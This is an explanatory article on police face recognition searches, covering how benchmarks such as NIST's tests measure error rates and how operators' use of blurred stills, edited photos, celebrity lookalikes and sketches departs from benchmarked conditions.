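# Operator input practices and the gap between benchmarked and deployed AI performance

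## How does a police face search work, and what do its benchmarks test?

A benchmark is a standard test of an AI system on inputs the testers chose, and the score holds for inputs of that kind. Users choose their own inputs, and when these differ from the tested ones, the score can be a poor guide to how often the system will be wrong.

Police face searches are the best documented example. Software compares a picture of an unknown person with a database of identified faces and returns the most similar ones. In official tests with good photographs, the best algorithms miss roughly one person in 800 when searching among 12 million. But police officers have also searched with blurred stills, artists' sketches and, in one New York case, a photograph of the actor Woody Harrelson, because a suspect looked like him. The *operator* is the person who chooses, prepares and submits the input. The *deployer*,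 here usually a police force, is the organisation that puts the system to use and sets the operators' rules. *Input practice* is how operators habitually choose, edit, replace or resubmit inputs.

### From a video still to a name

The court records of *Williams v. City of Detroit* give an unusually full account of one search. Police had wrongly arrested Robert Williams for theft based on a face search, the first publicly reported arrest of this kind. Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues (2025) used the records to reconstruct the procedure in *Peepers & Pixels*, but they warn that agencies differ in their steps and tools.

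The Williams case began with three stills of low pixel density, taken from surveillance video of an unknown thief. A *probe image* is a picture of an unknown person that an operator submits to a face search. Guidance from the Major Cities Chiefs Association asks for a human expert to judge whether the picture is suitable before the search. The assessment in this case was "poor", and the search went ahead.

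The software first locates the face in the picture and aligns it. A neural network then converts the face into a *template*, a string of numbers. Developers train the network so that two photographs of one person yield similar templates and photographs of different people yield dissimilar ones. According to *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a talk by a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), modern systems share this sequence, although each developer treats its own methods as intellectual property.

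The *gallery* is the database of identified faces that the software searches. It holds a template for each photograph, along with the person's name or other details. Detroit's search covered about 49 million images from current and expired Michigan driving licences, state identity cards, and arrests across the state. The software compares the probe template with every template in the gallery. ROC (2025), the American company that made one of the two search engines in the Williams case, reports a search time of 1.45 seconds for 12 million records.

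Each comparison produces a *similarity score*, the algorithm's measure of how alike the two faces are. Every developer has its own scale, so a score of 0.9 doesn't mean there is a 90% chance that the pictures show the same person. Grother ran two photographs of John Lennon, taken about five years apart, through four algorithms. One that the company Paravision delivered in 2025 gave the pair 0.4118. Fewer than one in two million pairs of different people would score that high, so this was a strong match. A 2014 algorithm from NEC gave the same pair a higher score, 0.562, but about one in 500 pairs of different people would reach that score on NEC's scale, and the match failed.

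The system ranks the gallery by score and returns the top images as a *candidate list*. In Detroit, the ROC and NEC engines each returned 243 candidates. An expired licence photograph of Williams ranked ninth on the ROC list but was not on the NEC list. His current licence photograph was also in the gallery but appeared on neither list. According to Merino and colleagues, the image analyst seems to have relied more on the ROC list because the ROC software dated from about 2018 and NEC's from 2011.

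A human *reviewer* then compares the candidates with the probe image and decides whether to report one of them. The analyst in the Williams case found several features that the two faces shared, noted again that the probe image was poor, and selected Williams. The reported name goes to an investigator as a lead. A *false lead* names the wrong person, as this one did.

### Two error rates

The errors a search can make depend on whether the gallery contains another picture of the person sought, called the *mate*. The operator usually does not know this beforehand. If there is a mate, the search can miss it, and if there is none, any name the search returns is wrong.

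Testers therefore measure the two situations separately. NIST (2019) uses N for the number of people in the gallery, R for the number of candidates someone examines, and T for the *threshold*, the lowest similarity score at which the system returns a candidate.

- The **false negative identification rate**, FNIR(N, R, T), is the share of searches for people in the gallery that fail to return the mate among the first R candidates with a score of at least T.
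- The **false positive identification rate**, FPIR(N, T), is the share of searches for people *not* in the gallery that return at least one candidate with a score of at least T.

A longer candidate list lowers the false negative identification rate (FNIR), because a correct match in twentieth place counts as found if the reviewer looks at twenty faces. The list length, R, does not affect the false positive identification rate (FPIR), because a single wrong candidate is enough to make a false positive. Raising the threshold lowers the FPIR and raises the FNIR. Either rate is incomplete without the other, since a vendor could advertise almost any FNIR by allowing more false positives.

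Gallery size matters more than newcomers tend to expect. Suppose that two photographs of different people reach the threshold with probability FMR, the false match rate of a single comparison. A search for someone outside the gallery avoids a false positive only if all N comparisons stay below the threshold. If the comparisons are independent,

FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N,

which is close to N × FMR as long as that product is small. Grother gives the example of a casino that checks its visitors against 500 known cheats with an FMR of one in a million. The FPIR is then 1 in 2,000, and a day with 10,000 visitors brings about five false alarms. The same setting would be useless against Detroit's 49 million images. The expected number of false matches per search would be 49, and practically every search would return someone. To hold the FPIR at 0.3% with a gallery of 12 million, the FMR would have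 to be about one in four billion. Some algorithms depart from this formula and keep their FPIR roughly constant as the gallery grows, which is one reason for measuring the rate directly.

### A threshold or a fixed list

A deployer can run a search in two modes. In the first, the system returns only candidates that reach a threshold, so a search can return nothing. Aircraft boarding works this way, because false positives must be rare and staff should seldom have to step in. In the second, the system returns a fixed number of top candidates, such as 8 or 243, however low they score, which amounts to a threshold of zero. In Grother's example, eight candidates have scores from 3.142 down to 0.016. A threshold of 3.0 leaves only the first, because the second scored 2.998.

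Police have a good reason to want the list. NIST found in 2019 that for at least 5% of images, the search often ranked the mate first, but with a score so low that true and false matches were indistinguishable and a human had to decide. A threshold discards such hits. Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification* reports the effect for the company's own algorithm in searches of 12 million mugshots. Without a threshold, the algorithm failed to rank the mate first in 0.13% of searches. With a threshold that held the FPIR to 0.3%, it missed the mate in 0.65%. In about five searches per thousand, then, the right person ranked first but scored below the threshold.

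When the person sought is not in the gallery, the search still returns a full list, and every face on it is wrong. Grother puts the algorithm's false alarm rate in this situation at 100%. Suppose a police force runs 1,000 searches a year, 400 of them for people with no picture in the gallery. With a fixed list of 20 candidates, those 400 searches would give reviewers 8,000 wrong faces to examine, and reviewers could not tell from the format of the lists which searches were among the 400. With a threshold that held the FPIR to 0.3%, only about one of the 400 would return any candidates.

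Deployers can also combine the modes. Grother describes a version from Clearview AI, a company that sells face search to police, in which the operator in effect chooses the threshold too. In the example, the first pass uses a high threshold of 45 and returns nothing. The operator may then lower it to 42, which returns two candidates, scored 43.1 and 42.8.

NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) recommends accuracy by rank, without a threshold, for police investigations after an event. That is sound advice for comparing how well algorithms find people, but accuracy by rank counts only searches for people who have a photo in the gallery. The benchmark figure closest to police practice therefore contains no information about searches for people outside the gallery, where every candidate is a potential false lead.

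### The NIST evaluation

NIST runs the best-known public test of one-to-many face search. It was called the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) until 2023, when NIST split the programme in two, according to Biometric Update's *NIST splits FRVT into face biometrics and facial analysis evaluations*. The Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE) now covers face search. Developers from any country may submit an algorithm for free. NIST runs it as a black box on large collections of photographs that it does not release, so nobody can tune an algorithm to the test images.

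To measure the FNIR, NIST searches a gallery with probe images whose mates it knows are there, then counts the candidate lists on which the mate is missing or scores below the threshold. To measure the FPIR, it searches with probe images of people who have no mate in the gallery and counts the lists with any candidate at or above the threshold. The comparison of demographic groups uses 858,098 probe images and a gallery of 727,975 images of 349,746 people.

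Most of the photographs come from official encounters in which the subject knew about the camera. Mugshots form the largest galleries, with 12 million people. An attendant takes the visa photographs with a dedicated camera, and they are high quality, with a uniform pose, good exposure and no glasses. Border photographs are medium quality, and their head position, cropping and exposure vary. ROC describes the kiosk photographs as lower in quality or off-angle. Other sets contain webcam pictures, side views, or photographs of the same person taken ten or more years apart. Searches compare one named set with another, for instance kiosk photographs with a gallery of 1.6 million visa photographs.

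IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French developer, announced that it placed first in every type of mugshot search in the latest round, from the summer of 2026. It also reported over 40% fewer errors on the visa and border photographs than its 2025 entry. The announcement gives ranks and relative gains but no error rates, so the absolute figures here come from earlier reports. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reported an FNIR of 0.15% at an FPIR of 0.1% for an algorithm from NEC. On the 12 million mugshots, the best algorithm in Neurotechnology's account missed 0.12% at an FPIR of 0.3%. That agrees with the 99.88% success rate that Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* (February 2023) gave for IDEMIA.

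Results are very different on harder image sets. Paravision's *NIST FRVT 1:N Face Recognition Performance Assessment* (2020) covers searches that compare side views of the face with frontal photographs. Paravision's algorithm ranked first in the world on that set but missed 39% of the people sought. Aging also makes searches harder. Grother shows results for a 2024 Clearview AI algorithm on people whose gallery picture was taken in their early teens and whose probe image was taken ten years later.

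| Probe images | Gallery | Algorithm | FNIR | FPIR setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mugshots | 12 million mugshots | Best in test, about 2023 (Neurotechnology) | 0.12% | 0.3% |
| Side views | Frontal photographs | Best in test, 2020 (Paravision) | 39% | 0.1% |
| Border photographs, ten years after enrolment in early teens | 1.6 million border photographs | Clearview AI, 2024 (Grother) | 15.5% (female), 22.3% (male) | Not stated |

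The rows differ in year and threshold, so the ratios between them are rough, but changing the image set changed the miss rate by a factor of a hundred or more. By comparison, the miss rates of Neurotechnology's algorithm and the best one in the same mugshot test differed by about a factor of five. Which algorithm is best also depends on the images operators will submit. In the February 2023 results, IDEMIA led on the largest mugshot gallery, CloudWalk on side views and kiosk photographs, SenseTime on webcam pictures, and NEC on mugshots taken at least twelve years apart.

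The 39% miss rate on side views is an old figure, and algorithms have improved since. For a demonstration in 2026, Grother placed a 2004 portrait of himself in a gallery with 12 million other people and searched for it with snapshots from other years, using ten algorithms. A full profile from 2014 returned the portrait in first place with a high score, as did pictures in shadow and with the head steeply tilted. Three photographs gave worse results. One returned the portrait in first place but with a weak score, another returned it with only one algorithm, in fifteenth place, and the search with the last did not return it in the top 50 at all. The demonstration used a handful of pictures of one man, so it doesn't give an error rate, but it makes a 39% miss rate on side views unlikely for today's best algorithms.

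False positive rates vary by demographic group as well as by image. At one fixed threshold, an algorithm in NIST's demographic comparison had a false positive identification rate about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for Eastern European women. For another algorithm, the rates differed between groups by no more than a factor of three. NIST cautions that these rates do not carry over to other galleries, because they depend partly on how many people of each group the gallery holds. A police force that searches its own collection of arrest photographs therefore cannot take its false positive rate directly from NIST's public table.

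### What the test holds fixed

The main use of the leaderboard is to compare suppliers, so NIST has to test every algorithm on the same images under the same rules. Otherwise, an algorithm could rank higher just because its photographs were easier. But because NIST controls the inputs, the test leaves out most of what an operator does.

NIST chooses the probe image for each scored search, so it knows the image is a real photograph of the person sought. The standard scoring does not include drawings or photographs of lookalikes, though NIST did test sketches in a separate exercise. NIST has also cleaned its test sets over the years. For the 2021 edition of *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2021) appear to have removed profile views, tattoos and faces on T-shirts from the test images, which lowered the measured miss rates. This cleaning is sensible for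 comparing algorithms, but a police operator's files are not cleaned in this way.

The one-to-many sets contain little surveillance footage, which was the source of the probe image in the Williams case. NIST tested such footage separately in 2024, using elevated cameras and people who never faced them. That test is closer to the material police have, but it still measures the algorithm on footage that NIST selected. In an investigation, somebody has to decide which frame to extract.

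Each test image is submitted once, unedited. In practice, an operator who gets an unconvincing candidate list can try another still, sharpen the first one or lower the threshold, and each new attempt could produce a false positive. If the person sought is not in the gallery and the FPIR is 0.3%, five independent attempts would raise the chance of at least one false candidate to about 1.5%. Five versions of one picture are not independent, so the true figure would probably be lower, provided the edits do not make false matches more likely. A benchmark with one submission per image cannot measure the effect of repeated attempts.

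Benchmark scoring also stops at the candidate list, while a police search ends with a reviewer's decision, so Grother defines the system in police work as the algorithm plus the human. The system's false alarm rate depends on both. When the algorithm always returns a fixed number of candidates and the person being searched for isn't in the gallery, only the reviewer can prevent a false lead. The UK's National Physical Laboratory has tested systems that British police forces use, but the NIST leaderboard covers only the algorithm.

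Grother says a face recognition search will succeed "100% of the time", apart from complications such as twins, if the algorithm is a recent and leading one, the gallery holds a mate (another photo of the same person), the mate is not too old, nobody has manipulated the image, and the image has only limited quality problems. The deployer decides how recent the algorithm is, and Detroit's search in the Williams case ran partly on software from 2011. The operator decides whether to manipulate the image and whether to submit a poor one. The police are usually searching to find out whether the gallery holds a mate.

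## What images do operators actually submit?

On 28 April 2017, a surveillance camera in a New York CVS pharmacy recorded a man apparently stealing beer. His face was visible, but the image was partly obstructed and highly pixelated. Detectives submitted a still to the New York Police Department (NYPD) face search system, which returned no useful candidates.

The search might have failed because the gallery held no picture of the man, or because the algorithm could not match his picture to such a poor still. The detectives could not tell which, and they carried on as though the still was the problem. One of them, from the Facial Identification Section, which runs the department's face searches, thought the man looked like the actor Woody Harrelson. The detectives found sharp photographs of Harrelson through a Google image search and submitted those instead. From the new candidate list, they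 picked a person they believed was the man in the still. They sent the name to the investigating officers, and the police eventually arrested that person for petit larceny, New York's term for minor theft.

In the second search, the algorithm ranked the gallery by resemblance to Harrelson. The only connection between that list and the theft was a detective's impression of a pixelated picture. The detectives had to choose from the list by comparing the candidates with the same still that had been too poor for the algorithm. The published account ends with the arrest, so readers can't tell from it whether the method found the right person.

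*Garbage In, Garbage Out* (2019), a report from the Center on Privacy & Technology at Georgetown University's law school, made the case public. Tom Markiewicz, a detective in the Facial Identification Section, had described the search in a presentation in September 2018. Lawyers and students at Georgetown had also sued the NYPD for its face recognition records and obtained thousands of pages. One NYPD slide labels the method "celebrity comparison", which suggests that the unit saw it as a technique worth passing on rather than one detective's improvisation.

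Much of what the public knows about American input practice comes from this report, which relies heavily on the police's own slides, user guides and brochures. These documents are good evidence that a practice existed, but not of how often operators used it or how well it worked, because people tend to pick successful examples for presentations.

### Other people's faces

According to the Center on Privacy & Technology, NYPD analysts searched with celebrity photographs on multiple occasions after blurry or flawed pictures had failed to produce good leads. Besides Harrelson's photograph, they used one of a New York Knicks basketball player to look for a man wanted for an assault in Brooklyn. All the documented celebrity searches come from the NYPD, but other police forces may have done the same without documenting it.

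The NYPD also had a method that used only part of another person's face. A detective merged photographs of two similar-looking people into one image, which the unit called a "virtual probe", and searched with this composite face to find a real person. In one example, the investigator wanted an image that brought out the suspect's hairline, forehead, brows and nose. Someone from an earlier case had a similar hairline and forehead, so the investigator used Photoshop to combine that person's head with the suspect's picture.

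### Drawings and composites

A *composite* is a face that an artist draws or someone assembles in software from a witness's description. It has to show a complete face, even if the witness can't remember some features, such as the jaw.

When the Center collected its records, at least six American police departments allowed or encouraged searches with composites. The departments disagreed widely about whether this was sensible, and some vendors were more enthusiastic about it than their customers.

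| Organisation | Position on searches with composites |
|---|---|
| Maricopa County Sheriff's Office, Arizona | Told officers that they could search with artists' drawings and even sculpted busts |
| Washington County Sheriff's Office, Oregon | Presented the identification of a drawn face as a "real world example" |
| Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, Florida | Doubted that its system would give useful results, but permitted the searches |
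| Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department | Advised officers to use a photograph of a real person, since drawings would have "marginal success" |
| New York Police Department | Tried sketches and concluded that they "do not work" |
| Amazon Web Services (vendor) | Featured the Washington County example in a presentation on its Rekognition software |
| Cognitec (vendor) | Promoted its software for identifying people in sketches as well as in photographs |
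| Vigilant Solutions (vendor) | Marketed tools for turning an artist's drawing into a "proxy image" for the search |

In 2011, a working group of 15 state and federal agencies wrote in a privacy assessment of face recognition that agencies should be allowed to identify suspects from artists' sketches. The Center also found indications that Maryland's Department of Public Safety and Correctional Services and the Northern Virginia Regional Information System would accept sketches, though it did not document particular searches there.

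The Pinellas County sheriff's office is unusual because it had considered the question and expected little from sketches, but still let operators submit them. Perhaps it saw no harm in a search that would usually find nothing. The decision also affected police agencies across Florida, which use the Pinellas system and were running about 8,000 searches a month on it in 2015.

Searches with sketches fail in the vast majority of cases, as the Center's report warned in 2019, but the practice has continued. Liberty Investigates, the journalism unit of the British civil liberties organisation Liberty, found that at least one UK police force was searching with photofit images, the British term for composites assembled from separate facial features. In Liberty's response on 31 March 2026, its director, Akiko Hart, called the practice "a reckless use of this technology" and said experts had told the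 organisation that recognition rates for such images were very poor (Liberty, 2026).

Liberty campaigns against the spread of police face recognition, and in the same statement it asked the government to halt the rollout until stronger laws were in place. That is a reason to be cautious about its wording, but hardly a reason to doubt that the searches took place. Liberty does not name the force there or say how many searches there were. "At least one" could mean one force with one photofit or several forces with hundreds.

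### Edited photographs

Most edits start from a real photograph of the suspect. An operator might only brighten a dark picture or correct its colours, which doesn't change the shapes of the facial features. The NYPD went much further and described its edits in its slides.

Some editing techniques made a suspect's expression look more like a mugshot. For "removal of facial expression", a detective might replace an open mouth with a closed one. In the NYPD's example, detectives searched Google for "Black Male Model" and pasted a model's lips over the suspect's mouth. "Insertion of eyes" meant replacing closed eyes with open ones, also from a Google search. Markiewicz described a case in which the suspect was looking to one side and the search produced no leads. After a detective pasted in eyes that faced the camera, the search produced a possible match.

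Other techniques filled in parts of the face that the camera had missed. If only one side was visible, a detective could copy it, flip it and join the two halves, adding pixels where needed so the result looked like one natural face. Real faces are not symmetrical, so the new half is a guess. When the lower part of one suspect's face was covered, a detective created the left cheek and the entire chin with the clone stamp, which copies pixels from one area to another. Detectives could also apply a blur effect to overexposed or low-quality pictures, which added pixels until the image had a nose, mouth and brow similar to the suspect's.

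The NYPD and other agencies also used software that builds a 3D model of the head from a photo in which the face is turned away from the camera or only partly visible. The software models the visible part of the face and estimates the rest from that part and the measurements of an "average" face. It then rotates the model to face forwards, as in a mugshot, and the operator searches with that view. The NYPD's records include user guides for products from Animetrics and DataWorks Plus. Unlike the clone stamp, this software doesn't require the detective to guess what the missing parts look like, but the hidden side of the face is still an estimate.

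Detectives had good reason to want frontal views, because the algorithms of the 2010s handled side views poorly. Grother's 2026 demonstration suggests that operators with the latest software have much less need for a rotated model. This improvement doesn't help operators whose deployer still runs old software, as Detroit did in the Williams case.

"Facial Recognition: Art or Science?", a white paper published by the vendor Vigilant Solutions in 2016, described face search as partly both. The art was in modifying a poor picture so that the system would be more likely to return possible matches. The paper's writer, Rodger Rodriguez, was a former NYPD detective who had helped to set up the department's face recognition programme, so the company was in effect offering New York's methods to other forces. The Center on Privacy & Technology concluded from agencies' replies to its records requests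 and from the features of vendors' software that editing before a search was common practice in the United States. However, the examples of pasted lips and invented chins are all from New York, and it isn't clear how many other forces went that far.

The algorithm makes a template from whatever face is in the picture, and it cannot distinguish a suspect's own mouth from one pasted in from a photo of a model. The Center gives a hypothetical example in which a photograph shows only 60% of a suspect's face. After a detective fills in the rest, the search could return a candidate with a confidence rating of 95%, and the rating would not show the operator that 40% of the face was invented. A similarity score is not a probability, but the concern is reasonable because a high score on an edited image could mean that the candidate resembles the edit.

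The Center also compares the practice with fingerprint work. If an examiner drew in the missing ridges of a smudged print, or mirrored half a print to complete it, it would cause a scandal, and courts might have to review thousands of cases. Police could reply that an examiner presents a fingerprint match in court as evidence of identity, whereas a face search only suggests whom to investigate. The comparison therefore depends on investigators treating the two results alike.

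### Unedited stills and snapshots

An operator can also submit a picture as it arrived. Even then, somebody has to decide that it is good enough to search with, as happened with the poor-quality still in the Williams case.

Every police force in England and Wales uses face search on recorded images. The British government's guide *Police use of facial recognition* lists CCTV, mobile phones, dashcams, doorbells and social media as sources. Investigators choose images from the footage they gather and send them to someone else to search, so two people share the operator's role. The investigator may never see how the software responds to an image, and the person running the search works with whatever the investigator sent. American police have also searched with scans from photo albums and with social media pictures that had filters on them, which may have smoothed the skin or enlarged the eyes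 before the police received the pictures.

The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner (2025), who oversees how the Scottish police use biometric data, reviewed Police Scotland's image searches in 2023–24. The force searched the Police National Database, which holds custody photographs from across the UK, with 3,813 probe images from CCTV, crime scenes and similar sources. It searched a separate national database of child abuse images with another 193. Almost 98% of the searches gave no lead, and the force had no specific policy for such searches.

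Figures for the whole UK look completely different. UK police ran 291,341 facial recognition searches with recorded images in the year to 31 March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match. These numbers come from *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a summary by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, of a November 2026 report by His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services (HMICFRS), which inspects the police in England and Wales.

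A lead from about 2% of searches and a possible match from 74% can both be correct. Most likely, the inspectorate's 74% counts searches in which the software returned a candidate, while the Scottish 2% counts those that still had a lead after someone reviewed the candidates. The years also differ, and the software and its settings may too. Neither figure measures image quality. A search can fail because the still is blurred, because the gallery has no photograph of the person, or because a careful reviewer rejects every candidate. Even a drawn face will resemble someone, so a photofit search could easily be among the 74%.

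Forces also differ in how readily they search. The Scottish review reports that the Metropolitan Police in London ran 31,078 searches on the Police National Database in 2023–24, about eight times as many as Police Scotland. London has fewer than twice as many inhabitants as Scotland. Some of the difference may come from London's cameras and the kinds of crime there, but it probably also reflects what officers in each force consider worth submitting.

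Better software has made British police more willing to search. Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing* reports that searches of the Police National Database rose from 3,360 in 2014 to nearly 20,000 in 2021. An upgrade then replaced the search algorithm, and the number rose to 85,000 in 2022. The inspectorate's count of 291,341 searches may include other databases, so it may not be fully comparable with the earlier figures, but the trend is clearly upward. If officers now submit pictures that they would once have thought hopeless, the average probe image may have become worse while the algorithm improved, but nobody has published the data needed to check this.

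The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, audited police use of face recognition and published its findings in August 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports that forces complied less well when searching recorded images than when using live face recognition, where cameras scan passers-by. The improvements the regulator wanted included using images from "appropriate sources" and keeping clear records of where personal information comes from.

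### The police defence

When critics object to these practices, the police point to what happens after the search. The NYPD told its detectives in a March 2012 memo that a possible match is not a positive identification and does not give them probable cause to arrest anyone. They must investigate further first. By this reasoning, an odd probe image does little damage, because the investigation will clear anyone wrongly matched, and a correct match gives the police a suspect they would otherwise have missed.

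This defence works only if the further steps are independent of the search, and the NYPD did not define which steps were required or how many were enough. The Center describes a New York case in which officers texted a witness a single photograph from a face search with the question "Is this the guy…?" The witness said yes, and the officers made an arrest without holding a lineup. In Jacksonville, Florida, officers who had taken part in an undercover drug deal arrested a man after looking at his photograph, which the face search had presented as the most likely match. In both cases the check was a look at a face that the software had already selected for its resemblance to the suspect, so an innocent lookalike could easily pass. The Center does not link either arrest to an edited image or a celebrity photograph, so these cases are evidence about the safeguard and not directly about the inputs.

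British police have made a similar argument. After tests found demographic bias in a face search algorithm, the government said the police were confident that training and established procedures protected the public from the effects. The government also asked HMICFRS to carry out an inspection, which the National Police Chiefs' Council supported. CaraComp reports that the inspectors then found that some officers had relied too heavily on possible matches without sufficient checks. They did not find this problem everywhere, but the "leads only" rule is supposed to prevent it.

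Police and vendors also argue that editing makes otherwise useless pictures usable. Markiewicz's example of the replaced eyes partly supports them, because the first search failed and the second produced a possible match. But a possible match is not a confirmed identification, and a single success doesn't show how many edited images produced no useful lead or led to the wrong person.

The argument is also stronger for some edits than for others. When a detective replaces only the eyes, most of the face in the probe image is still the suspect's, and a reviewer can check everything except the eyes against the original photograph. The reviewer has less to compare if the detective has invented a cheek and a chin. The argument doesn't apply to the Harrelson search, because nothing in that probe image came from the suspect.

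The NYPD tried searching with sketches and decided that they did not work, so it judged at least one technique by its results. Markiewicz reported this in a September 2018 presentation, but in the same presentation he described the celebrity searches and the pasted eyes as the unit's methods.

### What nobody has counted

The most detailed figures on results also come from New York. An NYPD record covers October 2011 to April 2017, roughly the first five and a half years of the department's face searches. It lists 2,878 arrests, 549 other identifications, 385 identifications still pending and 5 misidentifications. These 3,817 results appear in the record as "possible matches".

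The total number of searches must have been higher than 3,817, although the Center calls that figure the number of searches in one footnote. The four categories add up to exactly 3,817, and none of them includes searches that found nobody, like the first one with the CVS still. Treating the figure as the total would make it look as if three out of four searches ended in an arrest. Markiewicz expected about 8,000 cases to involve a face search in 2018 alone.

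The five misidentifications amount to 0.13% of the possible matches, but this is only a minimum error rate because it includes only the errors that somebody discovered and recorded. An innocent person would still appear among the arrests if they pleaded guilty to a minor charge, if their case was still open when the police compiled the figures, or if it collapsed for another reason.

The record also doesn't break down the 2,878 arrests by type of probe image, such as a clear photograph, one with pasted lips or an actor's portrait. It is therefore impossible to say how common any of these practices was in New York, or whether one produced more wrong names than another. The Harrelson arrest may not be in the record at all, because the theft took place on 28 April 2017, within days of the end of the period. Many other American agencies don't closely track even how many searches they run or how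 many lead to an arrest.

British records have gaps too. The HMICFRS inspectors found that the police did not always log their use of face search, so a person could become a suspect with no record of why. The count of 291,341 searches does not show how many began with a photofit or an edited still.

Court cases could reveal more of these images, since American prosecutors must give the defence any evidence that may clear the accused. But public defenders in six places, including New York, Washington and San Francisco, told the Center that they did not usually learn what role a face search had played in identifying their clients, let alone whether the probe image showed a merged face or a celebrity. By 2016, Pinellas County's face search system had been running for 15 years, and prosecutors had never given the public defender's office any information about a search.

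## What does a search return when the image is a sketch or another person's photo?

Police records do not separate searches that use sketches or celebrity photographs from other searches, so the best evidence on how well such searches work comes from experiments. Researchers have tested sketches several times. For lookalikes, they have measured how similar an algorithm rates different people's faces, which only partly shows how well a search with a lookalike's photograph works.

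Unlike a sketch or a photo of someone else, a blurred still records the suspect's face, so a wider jaw would change some of the pixels. A wider jaw would change a sketch only if the witness noticed, remembered and described it, and the artist drew it as the witness meant. The Harrelson photograph would have been the same whatever the thief's jaw looked like. A better algorithm can extract more from a blurred still, but it cannot recover a feature that the witness forgot.

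### From memory to drawing

The witness usually describes the face in an interview, often days after the crime, and then asks the artist or software operator for changes until the likeness stops improving.

Frowd, Carson and colleagues (2005), in *Contemporary composite techniques*, tested how well people could recognize a face from a composite made from someone else's memory. Fifty participants each looked for one minute at a photograph of a celebrity they did not know. Two days later, a trained artist or operator interviewed them using the British police method, in which they pictured the face again, described it freely, and then answered prompts about each feature. Each pair then made a composite, either by hand or with one of four computer systems. When other people were asked to name the celebrities, they correctly named only 3% of the composites overall and 8% of the hand-drawn sketches.

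The two-day delay probably made a large difference. In an earlier study with a similar design, the interview took place after three to four hours, and people correctly named about 20% of the composites from the two best computer systems. The participants also had an easier task than many real witnesses, because they had a full minute to view a clear photograph and were not afraid. However, composite software has changed since 2005, and naming a face is a different task from searching a gallery, since a composite that nobody can name can still somewhat resemble its subject.

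Frowd and colleagues also review experiments with an older program, Mac-A-Mug Pro. People who could look at the target's face while they worked made high-quality composites, but those who worked from memory made poor ones, even of someone they knew well. The program was the same in both cases, so the results of any test of sketch searches depend heavily on whether the person who made the sketch could see the target's face.

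### Sketch searches with ordinary software

*Sketch Based Face Recognition* (2013), by Klum, Han and colleagues at Michigan State University, tested face search software from Cognitec, one of the vendors that promoted their products for use with sketches. Each search of a 10,000-image gallery returned 200 candidates. The correct person was among them for 4.1% of the forensic sketches, which artists draw from witnesses' descriptions, and for 6.7% of the composites made with software.

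The 200 candidates are 2% of the gallery, so 200 faces picked at random would include the mate in 2% of cases. The search with forensic sketches did only about twice as well. In 24 out of 25 searches, a reviewer would have had 200 wrong faces to look through, although the right person was in the gallery. Klum and colleagues compared three commercial products on a larger gallery of 100,000 mugshots from Pinellas County and again found that the products "perform poorly" with composites.

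NIST got better results but still concluded that "sketch searches mostly fail." In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Performance of Face Identification Algorithms*, Grother and Ngan (2014) searched with sketches of people whose photographs they had placed among 640,000 mugshots of others. Even when each search returned 50 candidates, with no minimum score, the five best algorithms missed the right person 73.3% to 81.5% of the time.

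Still, the best algorithm found the mate in more than a quarter of searches. Fifty faces picked at random from that gallery would include the mate about once in 13,000 attempts. NIST's artist drew each sketch while looking at the person's photograph, so Grother and Ngan describe the accuracy as a probable "best case". The drawing method may not explain the whole gap between the two tests, because they used different algorithms, but the experiments with Mac-A-Mug Pro suggest that it explains much of it.

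Software designed for sketches can do better than general face search. *Method developed to match police sketch, mug shot* (2011), a Michigan State University press release, announced one such program, by Anil Jain and Brendan Klare, which compares features such as the shape of the eyes, nose and chin instead of matching pixels. The sketches came from real crimes in which the criminal was later identified, and the gallery held more than 10,000 mugshots. According to Klare, "45 percent of the time we had the correct person."

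The release does not give the rank the correct person had to reach. The figure probably refers to a long candidate list, since the same laboratory counted the top 200 candidates in its 2013 test. Solved cases may also have better sketches than unsolved ones, especially if the sketch helped to solve them. Even so, 45% is a large improvement on a commercial product that barely beat chance, and it shows that forensic sketches contain information that ordinary software misses.

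### Faces from image generators

Newer systems turn a sketch or description into a realistic face and search with that face. In *IdentiFace* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the witness provides a written description and a rough sketch, and the police add a tiny, blurred image from a surveillance camera. An image generator combines these into a face. A recognition model then finds the closest face in a database and shows it to the witness. The witness can stop, undo the last change, or mark a part of the generated face to redo.

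With this method, the right person ranked first in 84% of searches on one set of photographs and 85% on another. The test involved no witnesses, so the results don't establish an advance on the 4.1% in the top 200. A neural network made the sketches from the correct photographs, and a language model that can read images wrote the descriptions from the same photographs. The blurred images were those photographs shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels. A program that had access to the correct photograph stood in for the witness. It undid any edit that made the face less similar to that photograph, unless the search still found the right person.

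Liu and colleagues also tested leaving out some inputs, with a single round of generation and no edits. With the description and blurred image but no sketch, a comparable generator put the right person first in 1.3% of searches on one set and 0.6% on the other. With the description and sketch but no blurred image, the figures were 53% and 44%. Nearly all the useful information therefore came from the sketch, which a real witness would have to supply from memory.

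The researchers ran a smaller trial with eight volunteers, who tried to recreate six faces. The database held those faces, a practice face, and 18,197 celebrity photographs. In 20 of 24 attempts, the right person ranked first within 20 minutes with at least one of two recognition models. The volunteers could see the correct photograph throughout, and each attempt ended as soon as the search found the right person. Real investigators could not apply that rule because they would not know who the right person was.

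All four failures involved the same two faces, and for each face the search kept returning one particular wrong person. An investigator who saw the same name come up after several rounds of edits could easily mistake the repetition for confirmation.

Liu and colleagues show the witness a real person's face after every round to help the witness decide what to change, but this also creates a risk. If the culprit is not in the database, every face shown belongs to an innocent person, and the witness could gradually adjust the picture, and perhaps the memory, towards one of them. The trial could not detect this problem because all the people sought were in the database.

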